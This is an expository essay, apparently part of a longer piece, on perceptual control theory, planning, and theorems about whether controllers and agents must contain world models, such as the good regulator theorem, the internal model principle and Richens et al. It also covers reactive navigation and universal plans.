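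They also use reorganization to explain a form of psychotherapy, the Method of Levels. When two higher loops give a lower one incompatible references, a person's attention and reorganization tend to concentrate on the lower level, where the conflict appears. The conflict ends for good only when the level that sets the references changes, so the therapist keeps directing the client's attention to higher levels.

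### Programs and imagination

Powers thought that abstract reasoning takes place mainly at the program level. He used "program" to mean a network of tests and branches. A loop at this level perceives the whole network at once, whichever path the person takes through it.

A control system can follow a branching program without planning. "Use the tap if it runs, otherwise find a bottle" requires only a test of present conditions, and a thermostat's rule for switching the heating on and off has the same form. A hierarchy could run a very long program of this kind and remain reactive, as long as something had worked out the branches beforehand.

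However, Powers also described people doing what is ordinarily called planning at this level. In his example, someone comes home on a bicycle with the groceries and has to lock the door without letting the bicycle fall over. According to Powers, this person imagines possible sequences to find one that will work, guided by principles such as "don't blow it".

The imagination connection, which returns a reference to the higher loop as if it were a perception, makes this possible. Powers introduced it for a different purpose, to explain how people can picture a goal they haven't reached. In his theory, people experience only the perceptual signals that travel up the hierarchy, never the references that travel down. Someone trying to hold a knot in a rubber band four inches to the right of a mark should therefore see where the knot is and sense that it is in the wrong place, but not see the right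 place. Yet many people can close their eyes and picture the knot where it should be, so Powers concluded that some path must carry the reference into the perceptual channels.

This connection alone supports only limited planning. Suppose an upper loop perceives the sum of two lower perceptions and has a reference of 10. In imagination, it sends down references of 6 and 4, and the same numbers come back as perceptions. The upper loop perceives 10 and its error disappears, so 6 and 4 would be a satisfactory combination. This doesn't show that the lower loops could reach those values, because the numbers come back unchanged whatever the world is like. The thirsty person, for example, could imagine a full glass even if the water were cut off.

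*Perceptual Control and Human Data Fusion*, an online introduction to PCT, describes a fuller version of imagination. It compares imagination to a commander who wonders what it would be like if his troops took a hill, instead of ordering them to take it. At higher levels, the imagined output probably passes through a model of the world before it returns as a perception. A person builds this model from experience and training, and it may occupy parts of the control network that are not controlling anything at the time. The model can represent how an action's effects unfold over time, so it can show that a sequence will fail at its third step. The introduction calls testing outputs in this way "planning".

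### Whether the stack is still arational

One answer is that nothing essential has changed, because each part of the hierarchy still compares a perception with a reference and acts on the difference, and no single part weighs evidence or compares plans. *Control of perception should be operationalized as a fundamental property* (2011), a commentary by PCT researchers, takes a similar position. It treats what psychologists call cognitive control as a fundamental feature of behaviour that a hierarchical network of loops can model, rather than as the work of a separate component. On this view, planning is what some loops do while their outputs are disconnected from the muscles.

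The other answer is based on what the whole system does. The person with the bicycle predicts the results of several sequences and chooses one before acting, which is planning as defined here. The system's parts may be arational, but a chess computer can plan even though its transistors are arational too. Even without a world model, the connection lets a higher loop try out combinations of goals before acting on any of them. Adding a world model lets the loop predict their consequences too.

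The second answer seems right for Kennaway's question. A stack with programs but no imagination would still be arational, while the full system Powers proposed for human beings would not. So even if PCT is entirely correct, a person's ability to plan a journey or prove a theorem is no evidence that a plain stack could do the same.

### Doubts about the upper levels

The evidence for the hierarchy is strongest near the bottom. Powers started from spinal reflexes, which resist any disturbance to a muscle but would let the brain move the limb by changing the reflexes' references. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, found this part of the theory persuasive. Stimulating certain areas of a cat's midbrain makes the cat adopt a whole posture, such as getting ready to pounce, which suggests that these areas set references for many muscles at once.

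Tremors are another clue, because a badly tuned loop oscillates. Powers linked instability at the first level to a muscle tremor of about ten cycles per second, at the second to the Parkinsonian tremor of about three, and at the third to the even slower overshooting seen in people with damage to the cerebellum. The ratio of ten to three fits the rule that each level should be three or four times slower than the one below. But Alexander points out that Parkinson's disease usually involves the basal ganglia, whereas Powers located his second level in the brainstem.

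Alexander became sceptical at the upper levels, where the links to anatomy are weaker. Controlling the distance to another car is easy to define, but controlling "communism" is much harder to define. If Lenin controlled his level of communism, taking away his pen and paper should have made him do more for the cause in other ways. If it didn't, a defender of the theory could say that he had been controlling his social status instead. Alexander concluded that claims of this kind could be neither proved nor refuted. One of his readers replied that this experiment had already happened, and linked to an article about Lenin writing in invisible ink. That fits the theory, but Lenin might have done the same if he wanted status among revolutionaries.

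PCT researchers have a general method for such cases. They disturb the quantity that they think a person is controlling and see whether the person's actions cancel the effect. Powers, Abbott and colleagues, citing work by Robertson and colleagues, say that this test can be applied to perceptions as high as a person's self-image. The test partly answers Alexander, because if someone doesn't resist a disturbance to a quantity, the researcher must give up the claim that the person controls it, though the researcher can always propose another quantity. The broader claim, that people are always controlling something, can't be refuted this way. The test also requires a way to measure the quantity, and there is no agreed scale for some perceptions, such as communism.

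Powers claimed less for the upper levels than his critics sometimes assumed. He wrote in 1992 that researchers knew how to model only two of the eleven levels, intensity and sensation, and that the computations behind the others were mostly a mystery to him. He and Clark had once spent months ordering lists of words on a blackboard, but each week one of them would notice that the latest order made just as much sense with its top moved to the middle. He came to think that they should have been examining perceptions instead of words, but in 1995 he still called the hierarchy "a guess". Powers, Abbott and colleagues also describe the levels as tentative, especially the highest.

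Andrew Wilson favours ecological psychology, a school that studies how information in the environment guides action. In *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory* (2016), he agreed that behaviour is closed-loop control but raised a different objection: PCT has no theory of which information is available in a given task, so its followers can fit a model to whatever variable they choose. His example was Marken's model of people rotating two flags in rhythm. When people rotate the flags in opposite phase and speed up, they often slip into moving them symmetrically. Marken had acknowledged that his model didn't reproduce this, and Wilson thought it failed because it controlled the wrong perceptions.

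Marken replied in the comments that the theory's equations constrain it severely, and that a theory should be accepted or rejected based on its fit to data. He also challenged Wilson to produce a working model of the same flag task. Another PCT researcher argued that the eleven levels already specify the kinds of information that people control, and that a general theory can't describe every environment in detail. But the levels don't identify which relationship a person with two flags is controlling, so PCT relies on testing one candidate after another.

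### Active inference

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have developed, describes a similar hierarchy in different terms. Higher levels of the brain send down predictions of what the lower levels should be sensing, and prediction errors travel back up. The brain can reduce an error by revising the prediction or by acting until the sensation matches it. To raise an arm, the brain strongly predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and the muscles move the arm until those sensations arrive. In *Predictive Processing And Perceptual Control*, Alexander connected this idea with Powers's work.

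The simplest version of the mathematics shows how close the theories are. Let r be the predicted signal and p the actual one, and let w be the *precision*, the weight that the brain gives to the signal according to its reliability. The quantity to reduce is then w(p − r)²/2. If each unit of output o raises p by one unit, the output that reduces this quantity most steeply follows

do/dt = w(r − p)

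This is the integral term of an ordinary controller, with the prediction as its reference and the precision as its gain.

The theories differ over what can change r. In PCT, a loop's own error doesn't change its reference; only other parts of the system can. In active inference, r is also an estimate of the present state, so sensory evidence changes it. Suppose a higher level sets an arm position of 10 while the arm is still at 0. If the brain gives both signals equal weight, the prediction settles at 5. If it gives the signal from the arm a ninth as much weight as the other, the prediction settles at 9. To make a full movement, the brain must therefore discount the evidence that the arm hasn't moved yet.

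Weighting signals by their reliability is close to what Bayes' theorem prescribes, so this kind of system isn't arational even when it does no planning. Fuller versions of active inference also plan, by comparing the predicted results of possible actions. A plain PCT stack neither weights signals by reliability nor plans. Still, as long as the reference stays fixed, the equation above and an ordinary integral controller move the arm in exactly the same way. When a signal becomes noisy, however, a system that tracks precision responds to it less strongly, while a plain loop keeps the same gain unless another part of the stack changes it.

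## Proofs about whether a controller must model its world

Active inference puts a model of the world into every level of the hierarchy, whereas PCT adds one only for imagination. In 2009 Kennaway and his readers argued informally and at length about whether a controller needs a model at all. Since 1970, several theorists have also tried to settle parts of the question by proof.

### The dispute over the thermostat

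According to Kennaway, almost everyone new to control systems assumes that a controller must contain a model of what it controls. He offered the thermostat and the cruise control as counterexamples. He used "model" to mean signals inside the controller that relate to each other in the same way as the corresponding properties of the outside world. He found no such model in a thermostat. He also rejected the idea that the model was there implicitly, because, he wrote, "implicit" could not be distinguished from "not" in this context.

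He held his own robot to the same standard. It had no information about the terrain ahead, though people who watched it go round the side of a hill to reach a particle of food thought it had planned the route. The six-legged version he had put online contained 44 proportional controllers. He admitted only one model, that of the robot's own geometry, because the robot calculated its feet's positions from its joint angles and limb lengths.

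One reader proposed a looser test, by which a controller has a model of its environment whenever the two share *mutual information*. This means that inspecting the controller lets someone describe the environment in a shorter message. A thermostat passes because its sensor reading reveals the temperature. Kennaway replied that a thermometer passes too. The bend of a metal strip may count as a trivial model of the temperature, but both devices have the strip and only the thermostat controls the temperature. It does so because it has a rule for switching the heating, and that rule doesn't correspond to anything in the room.

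One of the readers who credited the thermostat's designer argued that a person who repeats an old decision in a familiar situation still acts rationally, and that a thermostat repeats its designer's decision in the same way. Kennaway still maintained that the finished device is "screened off" from its origins. The reader then restated the point without the word "rational", saying that some process had used evidence to fit the controller to its surroundings. Kennaway said he did not disagree with that.

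This part of the dispute was therefore about the meaning of words. Both sides gave the same account of what a thermostat does and how it comes to exist, and both would have expected an engineer to find the same parts inside one.

One reader raised a more technical objection that doesn't depend on vocabulary. For some control problems, a simple linear controller gives exactly the same outputs as an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so no amount of modelling could improve on it. One can then work backwards from the controller to the expectations that would justify it. For example, a proportional loop lags behind a steadily rising reference, as would a reasoner who always expected the reference to stay where it was. Adding an integral term removes the lag, as learning the trend would.

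The same reader noted that one controller can be optimal for several different problems. To infer the controller's implied model of the disturbances, an observer must first assume how its references will behave and how heavily each error is penalized. Success at a single task therefore doesn't determine the implied model. Theorists who wanted a firmer result have had to require more of the controller, such as zero error or success at many tasks.

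### The good regulator theorem

The best-known proof, in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), requires less than that a controller model its world. But the paper claimed to have changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and concluded that the brain, as far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

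In their set-up, the system is in some state S, the regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Each state of the system has a fixed probability, and the regulator is described completely by the probability of each action in each state. Conant and Ashby measured success by the *entropy* of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action by a mapping from S to R, so that each state of the system has one definite action.

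Suppose a laboratory stores a sample in a box. Half of all days are cold and half are warm. The table gives the sample's temperature in degrees.

| | Heater | Cooler | Ice bath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Warm day | 35 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose a regulator always uses the cooler on warm days but tosses a coin between heater and cooler on cold ones. The sample is then at 20 degrees three quarters of the time and at 5 degrees the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Moving some of the probability from 5 degrees to 20 makes the two outcomes more unequal, which always lowers the entropy, so the coin-tossing regulator isn't optimal. The same argument applies to any regulator whose possible actions in one state lead to different outcomes. All the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them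 and do just as well. The result is a mapping from states to actions, which completes the proof.

The regulator that heats on cold days and cools on warm ones produces outcomes with zero entropy, and so does one that uses the ice bath every day. Both are therefore optimal. Both are also mappings from S to R, because a mapping may assign the same action to every state. The ice-bath regulator therefore counts as a model of the weather in Conant and Ashby's sense, although it ignores the weather. Because entropy measures only how much the outcomes vary, this regulator is optimal even if the laboratory wanted the sample at 20 degrees and it holds it at 0.

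The difficulty remains even with a suitable target. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green sloped so that every putt ends in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator, and its angle is a function of the hole's position, but only because the angle never changes.

The theorem also covers fewer regulators than the paper's title suggests. If the laboratory had two identical ice baths and chose between them by tossing a coin, its regulator would still be optimal without being a mapping. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this and called such regulators unnecessarily complex. Thobani replies that a regulator that is simple in their sense, meaning free of randomness, may take extra work to build.

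Even when the mapping varies with the state, it specifies only what to do. The rule "heat when it is cold" would satisfy the theorem, and Kennaway found no model in rules of that kind. The proof does not require the regulator to represent how the weather changes or what the heater does.

Conant and Ashby also called ordinary feedback, or regulation by error, "primitive" because some variation always remains. As an example of something better, they described a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its brain temperature rises without falling first because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. But a loop with a second input from the skin could do this without any model of the air, as with the animal that learns to shiver early.

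### Wentworth's repair

In 2021 John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, proposed a version of the theorem in which the regulator does have to hold something like a model. He changed the set-up so that the regulator sees only some evidence about the system's state, and must store a summary of that evidence before it learns which task it will have to perform. Once it learns the task, it acts using only the summary.

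Suppose a caretaker looks at the sky each morning and leaves a note for the afternoon staff. The chance of rain is 10 per cent if the sky is clear, 10 if it is hazy, 30 if it is overcast and 60 if it is dark. If the staff's only task is to close a roof when rain is more likely than not, the note needs a single bit, "dark" or "not dark". But if they might instead have to cover something delicate whenever the chance of rain is above 20 per cent, the note must also separate an overcast sky from a clear one. With enough possible tasks, the note must give the chance of rain itself. It can still leave out whether the sky was clear or hazy, because that makes no difference to any task.

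Wentworth's result generalizes this. Suppose the tasks are varied enough that any two different probability distributions over the states call for different actions in at least one task. Then the smallest summary of the evidence that allows optimal action is equivalent to the full distribution given by Bayes' theorem, which is far more than a mapping from states to actions. A regulator that acts on this summary has weighed its evidence, so it isn't arational.

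The requirement to model its world doesn't apply to a thermostat, because it has only one task and doesn't have to store its evidence in advance. Loops in a stack do receive new tasks, since higher loops set their references, but when a reference changes, the loop can compare it with the current reading. The storage bottleneck matters for a system that must act on something it can no longer sense.

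### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved a stricter result for linear systems, called the *internal model principle*. To cancel every disturbance of some class perfectly, and to keep doing so when the system's properties change slightly, a feedback controller must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

The reason is visible in a single loop. Let e be the error, and let m be the contribution of some extra part that receives only the error. With a gain of 10, the loop obeys

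dp/dt = 10e + m + d

where d is the disturbance, as before. Suppose that the reference is constant and the error has gone to zero for good. The perception no longer changes, so dp/dt is zero, and 10e is zero as well. That leaves m = −d at every moment. The extra part must therefore produce an exact mirror image of the disturbance while its own input is zero, which it can do only if it generates the right signal by itself.

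The integral term, m′ = 25e, does this for a constant disturbance, because m keeps its value once the error is zero. For a disturbance that grows at a constant rate, the controller needs two integrators in series, so that the second keeps adding up the constant output of the first.

A wave calls for an oscillator. Suppose d swings between −1 and 1 every 3.1 seconds. The plain proportional loop lets the perception swing by 0.098 in each direction, and the integral term reduces that to 0.069. Now replace the integral term with

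m″ + 4m = 10e′

where e′ is the rate at which the error changes. When the error is zero, this part keeps swinging every 3.1 seconds on its own, and after a while it cancels the wave completely. If the waves start to arrive every 2.1 seconds instead, the perception swings by 0.096, exactly as much as it would without the oscillator. The copy helps only to the extent that it is accurate.

The tuned oscillator is a model even by Kennaway's definition, because its position and speed relate to each other as the height of the wave and its rate of change do. The integrator is a borderline case. It holds one number that stays constant, and Kennaway would probably have called it trivial. But the principle doesn't apply to his main examples, because neither a thermostat nor a proportional cruise control removes its error completely. Doubling the gain of the plain loop to 20 would halve the swing to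 about 0.05 without any model of the waves. Delay limits how far a designer can raise the gain, so the principle gives a reason to add a model where small errors matter and the disturbances follow a known pattern.

Wonham later extended the principle beyond linear systems, and Thobani examines that general version. It rests on four assumptions. The states of the controller and of the thing it controls must depend only on the source of the disturbances. The controller's history must be enough to work out the source's starting state. The error must eventually disappear, and the controller must run by itself while there is no error. If all four hold, the controller's states correspond one to one with the source's.

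Thobani argues that such mirroring is too easy to achieve. One of his counterexamples is the suspension spring of a bicycle on bumpy ground that gradually levels out. The length of the spring mirrors the height of the ground one to one, and the system satisfies all four assumptions. But the length matches the ground only because the ground is pushing on the spring at that moment, so nobody could take the spring off the bicycle and use it to simulate the trail.

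One could respond by requiring that the source have no influence on the controller while the error is zero. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where the waves alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach. If it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock then stays where it is, and radioactive decay inside it acts as a clock. The rock's position and the time together determine whether the current wave is high or low, so a suitable grouping of the rock's states mirrors the waves perfectly.

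Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that some agent or controller uses to succeed. The rock and the spring don't meet that standard, but the tuned oscillator seems to, because it can run by itself and its output cancels the next wave.

### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the claim that every good regulator must have a model, but they change what having a model means. Under their minimal definition of success, an observer decides which combinations of controller state and environment state count as good. A controller is a good regulator if, from at least some starting combinations, it and its environment stay in good combinations indefinitely. The definition covers both a thermostat that regulates a room and an animal that regulates its own body.

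They prove that an observer can interpret any such controller as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs change consistently with the controller's actions and sensor readings, and they always imply that the goal is met. The proof uses a set of combinations of controller and environment states in which the goal is met, and which the two systems never leave once they are inside it. In each of its states, the controller "believes" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that controller state in the set.

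A thermostat illustrates this. Suppose it turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21, and the room warms by half a degree a minute with the heating on and cools at the same rate with it off. The system then cycles through four states: on at 20, on at 20.5, off at 21, and off at 20.5. An observer can say that a thermostat whose heating is on believes the room is at 20 or 20.5 degrees. This belief implies that the room will be at 20.5 or 21 a minute later. If the sensor then shows that the room hasn't reached the upper limit, it must be at 20.5. But the heating is still on, so the ascribed belief is again "20 or 20.5", which includes the correct temperature but is vaguer than it could be. Virgo and colleagues allow a controller to lose information in this way, as long as it never excludes a possibility that the evidence leaves open.

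Virgo and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its ascribed belief never changes, and they call its model trivial. They place a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, at the other extreme. The thermostat's belief takes two values, which puts it much closer to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

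Their proof covers systems that change in discrete steps without randomness, and they don't consider the extension to random systems obvious. Within those limits, it partly supports both sides of the 2009 dispute. Readers who spoke of the thermostat's implicit model could have made their language precise and consistent. But the rule that heating warms the room is part of the observer's interpretation, and an engineer still wouldn't find it inside the device.

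### Agents that can pursue many goals

Kennaway's reader noticed that an agent's success at one task fits many possible models. Fewer models fit when the same agent must succeed at many tasks. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must encode a predictive model of its environment in its behaviour.

The environment has a finite number of states. For each action in each state, every possible next state has a fixed *transition probability*. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in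 its longest sequence.

The agent receives a goal as an instruction and acts on it, and it doesn't have to be perfect. It must achieve every goal up to depth n with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could manage. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's behaviour, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The estimate gets better as the agent handles longer goals and as its failure rate δ falls.

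In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a slippery cup 70 per cent of the time. The robot is told either to press a green button and then pick up the cup at most k times in ten attempts, or to press a red button and then pick it up more than k times. Since every attempt uses the same action, the robot can't influence the count, and its best strategy is to choose the more likely result. For k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35 per cent, so it presses red. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent, so it presses green. As the experimenter raises k from 0 to 10, the robot switches to green at 7, and dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives 0.7. Repeating the procedure for every action and pair of states recovers the whole model.

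A less reliable robot gives a less precise estimate. If it is guaranteed to achieve only half the best possible success rate, it may switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. The general formula gives looser error bounds. With ten attempts, which make a goal of depth 21, the error is at most 0.145 for a perfect robot and 0.205 for the less reliable one. With a hundred attempts, or depth 201, these bounds fall to 0.046 and 0.065.

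Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell as the goals got deeper, roughly as the formula predicts. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on agents being competent at every goal, though the evidence comes from one small artificial world.

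The requirement to model the world does not apply to short-sighted agents. An agent that must achieve every goal in the next step only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. It behaves the same whether that action works 90 per cent of the time and the alternative 10 per cent, or 51 per cent and 49 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, its behaviour places no useful limit on any transition probability.

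Other theorists have since extended the theorem, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), to agents that act partly at random and to worlds the agent sees only in part. If every state looks the same to the agent, however, its best behaviour in some versions of the problem reveals nothing about the probabilities. The paper also notes that the goals in the original proof require the agent to tell which of two events is more likely, not to move around intelligently. A robot that ran errands well but couldn't accept bets about cups would therefore fall outside the proof, although Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of goals would lead to the same conclusion.

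In these theorems, the agent is told its task, and the experimenter finds the model by changing the instruction. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that sees only its own history and has to infer its situation from it, so whatever model it needs must be in its memory.

A related theorem concerns changes in the world instead of the goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent stays close to the best possible performance under a large set of such changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model. This takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed world. For example, an agent may know that a cold window and condensation go together. That is enough until someone wipes the glass. To predict the result, the agent must know that the cold causes the condensation and not the reverse.

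The thermostat is consistent with this theorem. It copes with sunshine, guests and open doors without any causal model, but Richens and Everitt compare an agent with the best possible one, and the thermostat often falls short of that, as it did at the party.

### What the theorems require of a tall stack

The stack that drives a car receives its goal as a single number, the gap to the car in front. It can't take an instruction such as "reach the bridge and then the station, or the station and then the harbour". The theorem of Richens and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to it, and none of the other results implies that it must contain a model in Kennaway's sense. Adding more loops of the same kind doesn't change this, because the range of goals that the top level can accept matters more than the number of levels.

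A stack with something like Powers's program level could accept goals that involve sequences and choices. If it achieved nearly all of them about as well as possible, an experimenter could recover the transition probabilities of its world from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues write of agents that have *learned* a model, but their proof depends only on what the agent does, so it applies equally if the information came from evolution or a designer. Calling the model in such a stack "implicit" would not mean that it was absent, because a definite procedure can extract it.

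The information would also take up space. A world with 20 states and 5 actions can have up to 1,900 independent transition probabilities, 19 for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. A stack that was competent at many long goals would need far more adjustable parts than the 44 gains in Kennaway's robot, unless its world was regular enough for a few numbers to describe it.

This sense of "model" covers more than structures whose parts correspond to parts of the world. The robot with the cup might contain only a list that gives the button's colour for each value of k. Anyone who tries every value can work out the 70 per cent figure from the list, but no part of the robot represents the cup or the chance of picking it up.

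Such a robot also doesn't plan. It looks up one entry and presses the button, without predicting or comparing the results of its choices. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, and that the agent might not use it for planning. Even a controller that runs a model might not plan. The tuned oscillator produces the next wave before it arrives, but it has only one possible response, so it has nothing to compare. A purely reactive stack could meet the theorem's conditions if a designer, evolution or training had already worked out its responses.

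## Theoretical limits on acting without a plan

The robot with the cup succeeds because someone has already filled in its list. In the 1980s, several AI researchers began to build agents that did not plan, and others doubted that anyone could fill in such a list for harder tasks. The simplest doubt concerns obstacles.

### Detours

Suppose a robot's top loop always moves it in whatever direction reduces its distance from a charger. The charger is 10 metres to the east, behind a U-shaped wall whose open side faces the robot. The robot drives into the U and stops against the back wall, 6 metres from the charger. The arms of the U are 3 metres long, so to get out the robot would have to move more than 9 metres from the charger, and the loop opposes any move that increases the distance. More gain only presses the robot harder against the wall. The robot is stuck at a *local minimum*, a place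 where the distance is smaller than anywhere nearby that the robot can reach.

A wall-following loop alone doesn't free the robot. Suppose the robot turns left when it touches a wall, follows it, and heads for the charger again as soon as the way is clear. It follows the back wall to the corner and turns along the arm. The way east is now clear, so it drives to the back wall again.

Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, proved that a robot can reach a goal among unknown obstacles, if a path exists, by storing only a few numbers. Their robot is a point on a plane. It knows its own coordinates and those of its goal, but detects an obstacle only by touching it. It has no map, and its memory holds "a few computer words". It can move straight towards the goal, follow the edge of an obstacle, or stop.

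Under the first of their rules, Bug1, the robot heads for the goal until it hits an obstacle. It then follows the edge all the way round, recording the point nearest to the goal. When it gets back to where it hit the obstacle, it returns to the nearest point by the shorter way along the edge and heads for the goal again. From then on, it meets obstacles only at points closer to the goal than any point on the one it left, so it never meets the same obstacle twice. Only a finite number of obstacles lie within the starting distance of the goal, so the robot must eventually arrive unless the goal or the robot is walled in. In that case, the same obstacle still blocks the way at the nearest point, and the robot stops.

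The straight stretches add up to at most D, the initial distance to the goal. Each obstacle costs one full circuit and at most half a circuit more, so the whole path is at most

D + 1.5 × (sum of the perimeters)

For a goal 10 metres away and one obstacle with a perimeter of 12 metres, the limit is 10 + 18 = 28 metres.

Robotics texts class these rules as planning, and *Planning in Unknown Continuous Environments* calls them "a family of motion plans". They hardly plan in the narrower sense used here. Bug1 compares two routes only once per obstacle, when it picks the shorter way back to the point nearest the goal. A robot that always returned in the same direction, say clockwise, would still be certain to arrive, though it would need up to two circuits per obstacle, or 34 metres in the example.

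Under the second rule, Bug2, the robot follows the straight line from start to goal, goes round any obstacle it hits, and leaves the edge when it meets the line again at a point closer to the goal from which the way is clear. It does not make the comparison that Bug1 makes. If the obstacle is a square with sides of 3 metres, centred on the line, Bug2 travels 13 metres and Bug1 travels 25, while a planner with a map would travel 10.6 by cutting past the corners. Around a maze-like obstacle, Bug2 may cover the same stretch of wall several times, but it too always reaches the goal.

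A planner without the map loses much of its advantage. Lumelsky and Stepanov also proved that for any method there are layouts in which the path is at least as long as D plus all the perimeters, less an arbitrarily small amount. With the same figures, that is 22 metres. They imagine the robot exploring a dead-end corridor, then delete every piece of wall it didn't touch. The robot would have taken the same path without those pieces, since it never detected them. The bound holds for any robot that lacks complete information about the layout, including one that plans.

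The guarantee depends on the robot moving in a plane, where it can pass an obstacle only on the left or the right. In three dimensions there are infinitely many ways round. The guarantee also depends on the robot being able to go back. Suppose part of the obstacle's edge runs along a ledge that the robot can drop off but not climb. Bug1 requires a full circuit, so the robot goes over the ledge even if the goal was easy to reach from the other side. A guarantee of arriving within 28 metres is also of little use if the robot has only enough charge for 20.

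The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, identified a general assumption behind reactive systems, that the world is benign enough that a poor move seldom leads to a state from which there is no return. In a jigsaw, for example, a piece that fits is right whatever the player does next, so nobody has to look ahead. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but never pull them, a bad push may be impossible to undo, so the player does have to look ahead. Planning doesn't help a robot avoid a ledge that it can't perceive until it falls. It helps when the robot could infer the trap from things it can already perceive, but no single local cue marks it.

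### The size of a complete set of responses

A designer could try to identify every trap in advance. Marcel Schoppers proposed in 1987 that robots in unpredictable surroundings should use *universal plans*, which prescribe an action for every situation a robot might be in. A conventional plan is a sequence of actions, and it can fail if something unexpected happens partway through. In Schoppers's example, a baby keeps knocking over the blocks that a robot is trying to stack. With a universal plan, the robot looks at where the blocks are, takes the prescribed action and looks again, without doing any planning while it works.

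In *Universal Planning* (1989), the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg argued that a universal plan, which specifies in advance what to do in every possible situation, would usually be too large to store. With n independent yes-or-no sensors, a robot can be in 2^n situations. If the robot only decides whether to act in each one, there are 2^(2^n) different universal plans. Three sensors give 8 situations and 256 plans. Twenty give about a million situations, and the number of plans has more than 300,000 digits.

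Ginsberg assumed that the robot stores its plan as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two signals into one. There are 16 possible types of gate, and each of its inputs can come from any sensor or any other gate. With g gates and one output, the number of possible circuits is therefore at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

With 20 sensors, circuits need about 31,000 gates before there are as many possible circuits as plans. With 30 sensors they need about 20 million, and with 40 about 15 billion. Very few plans fit in smaller circuits. With 20 sensors, circuits of 30,000 gates can produce fewer than one plan in 2^36,000. Grouping similar actions together doesn't help, because these figures already assume only two choices, acting or not acting.

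Ginsberg's test case was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can form more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Nils Nilsson, another Stanford researcher, had produced a universal plan for the task, but it relied on special sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move next. Ginsberg objected that such sensors already compute much of the solution. A sensor that reported "take action 1 now" would make any universal plan trivial.

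He thought stored responses were reasonable for walking or playing a video game, and he did not dispute that a designer could prepare for all the fairly likely contingencies. But he doubted that anyone could compactly store the decisions he might make when faced with the baby, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, depending on whose baby it was. He defined cognitive behaviour, roughly, as behaviour that improves when the agent puts more mental effort into it, and a stored response doesn't improve in this way.

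### Structure and stored state

Ginsberg's count shows that almost all universal plans are huge, but the plans that useful tasks require may be exceptions. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, pointed out that the same argument would rule out vision, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. It would also rule out ordinary business data processing. Both tasks are feasible because they have structure, and Chapman expected everyday activity to have such structure too.

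David Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in one day. It copies any stack of lettered blocks, and he showed it solving a problem with 45 blocks, which can form about 10^56 configurations. Its central system is a circuit of 152 gates. The circuit directs a visual system that can place a handful of markers on the scene, move them, and report what lies under each, so it works without a list of where the blocks are.

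Blockhead starts by placing a marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy. If that block has an "e" on it, the program places a second marker on another "e" block and moves a third marker up from there until it reaches empty space. It moves any blocks on top of this second "e" to the table, one at a time. It then puts the "e" in place, moves the first marker up one block and repeats the process. Blockhead doesn't distinguish between the many possible piles on top of a block, because it clears them all the same way.

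Blockhead also depends on what its sensors provide. Its visual system can find a block with a given letter on request, and although it is supposed to work from images, it reads the block positions directly from the simulation. The count of 152 gates therefore excludes a great deal of machinery. The visual operations are still more general than Nilsson's sensors, because finding, marking and moving along a line would be useful for many tasks, and none of these operations indicates which block to move next.

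The markers are also a form of memory, which a universal plan lacks, so Blockhead can respond differently to the same scene depending on where its markers are. Chapman cites an analysis of vision by John Tsotsos in which adding a little stored state reduced the required circuitry from exponential to linear in the number of pixels.

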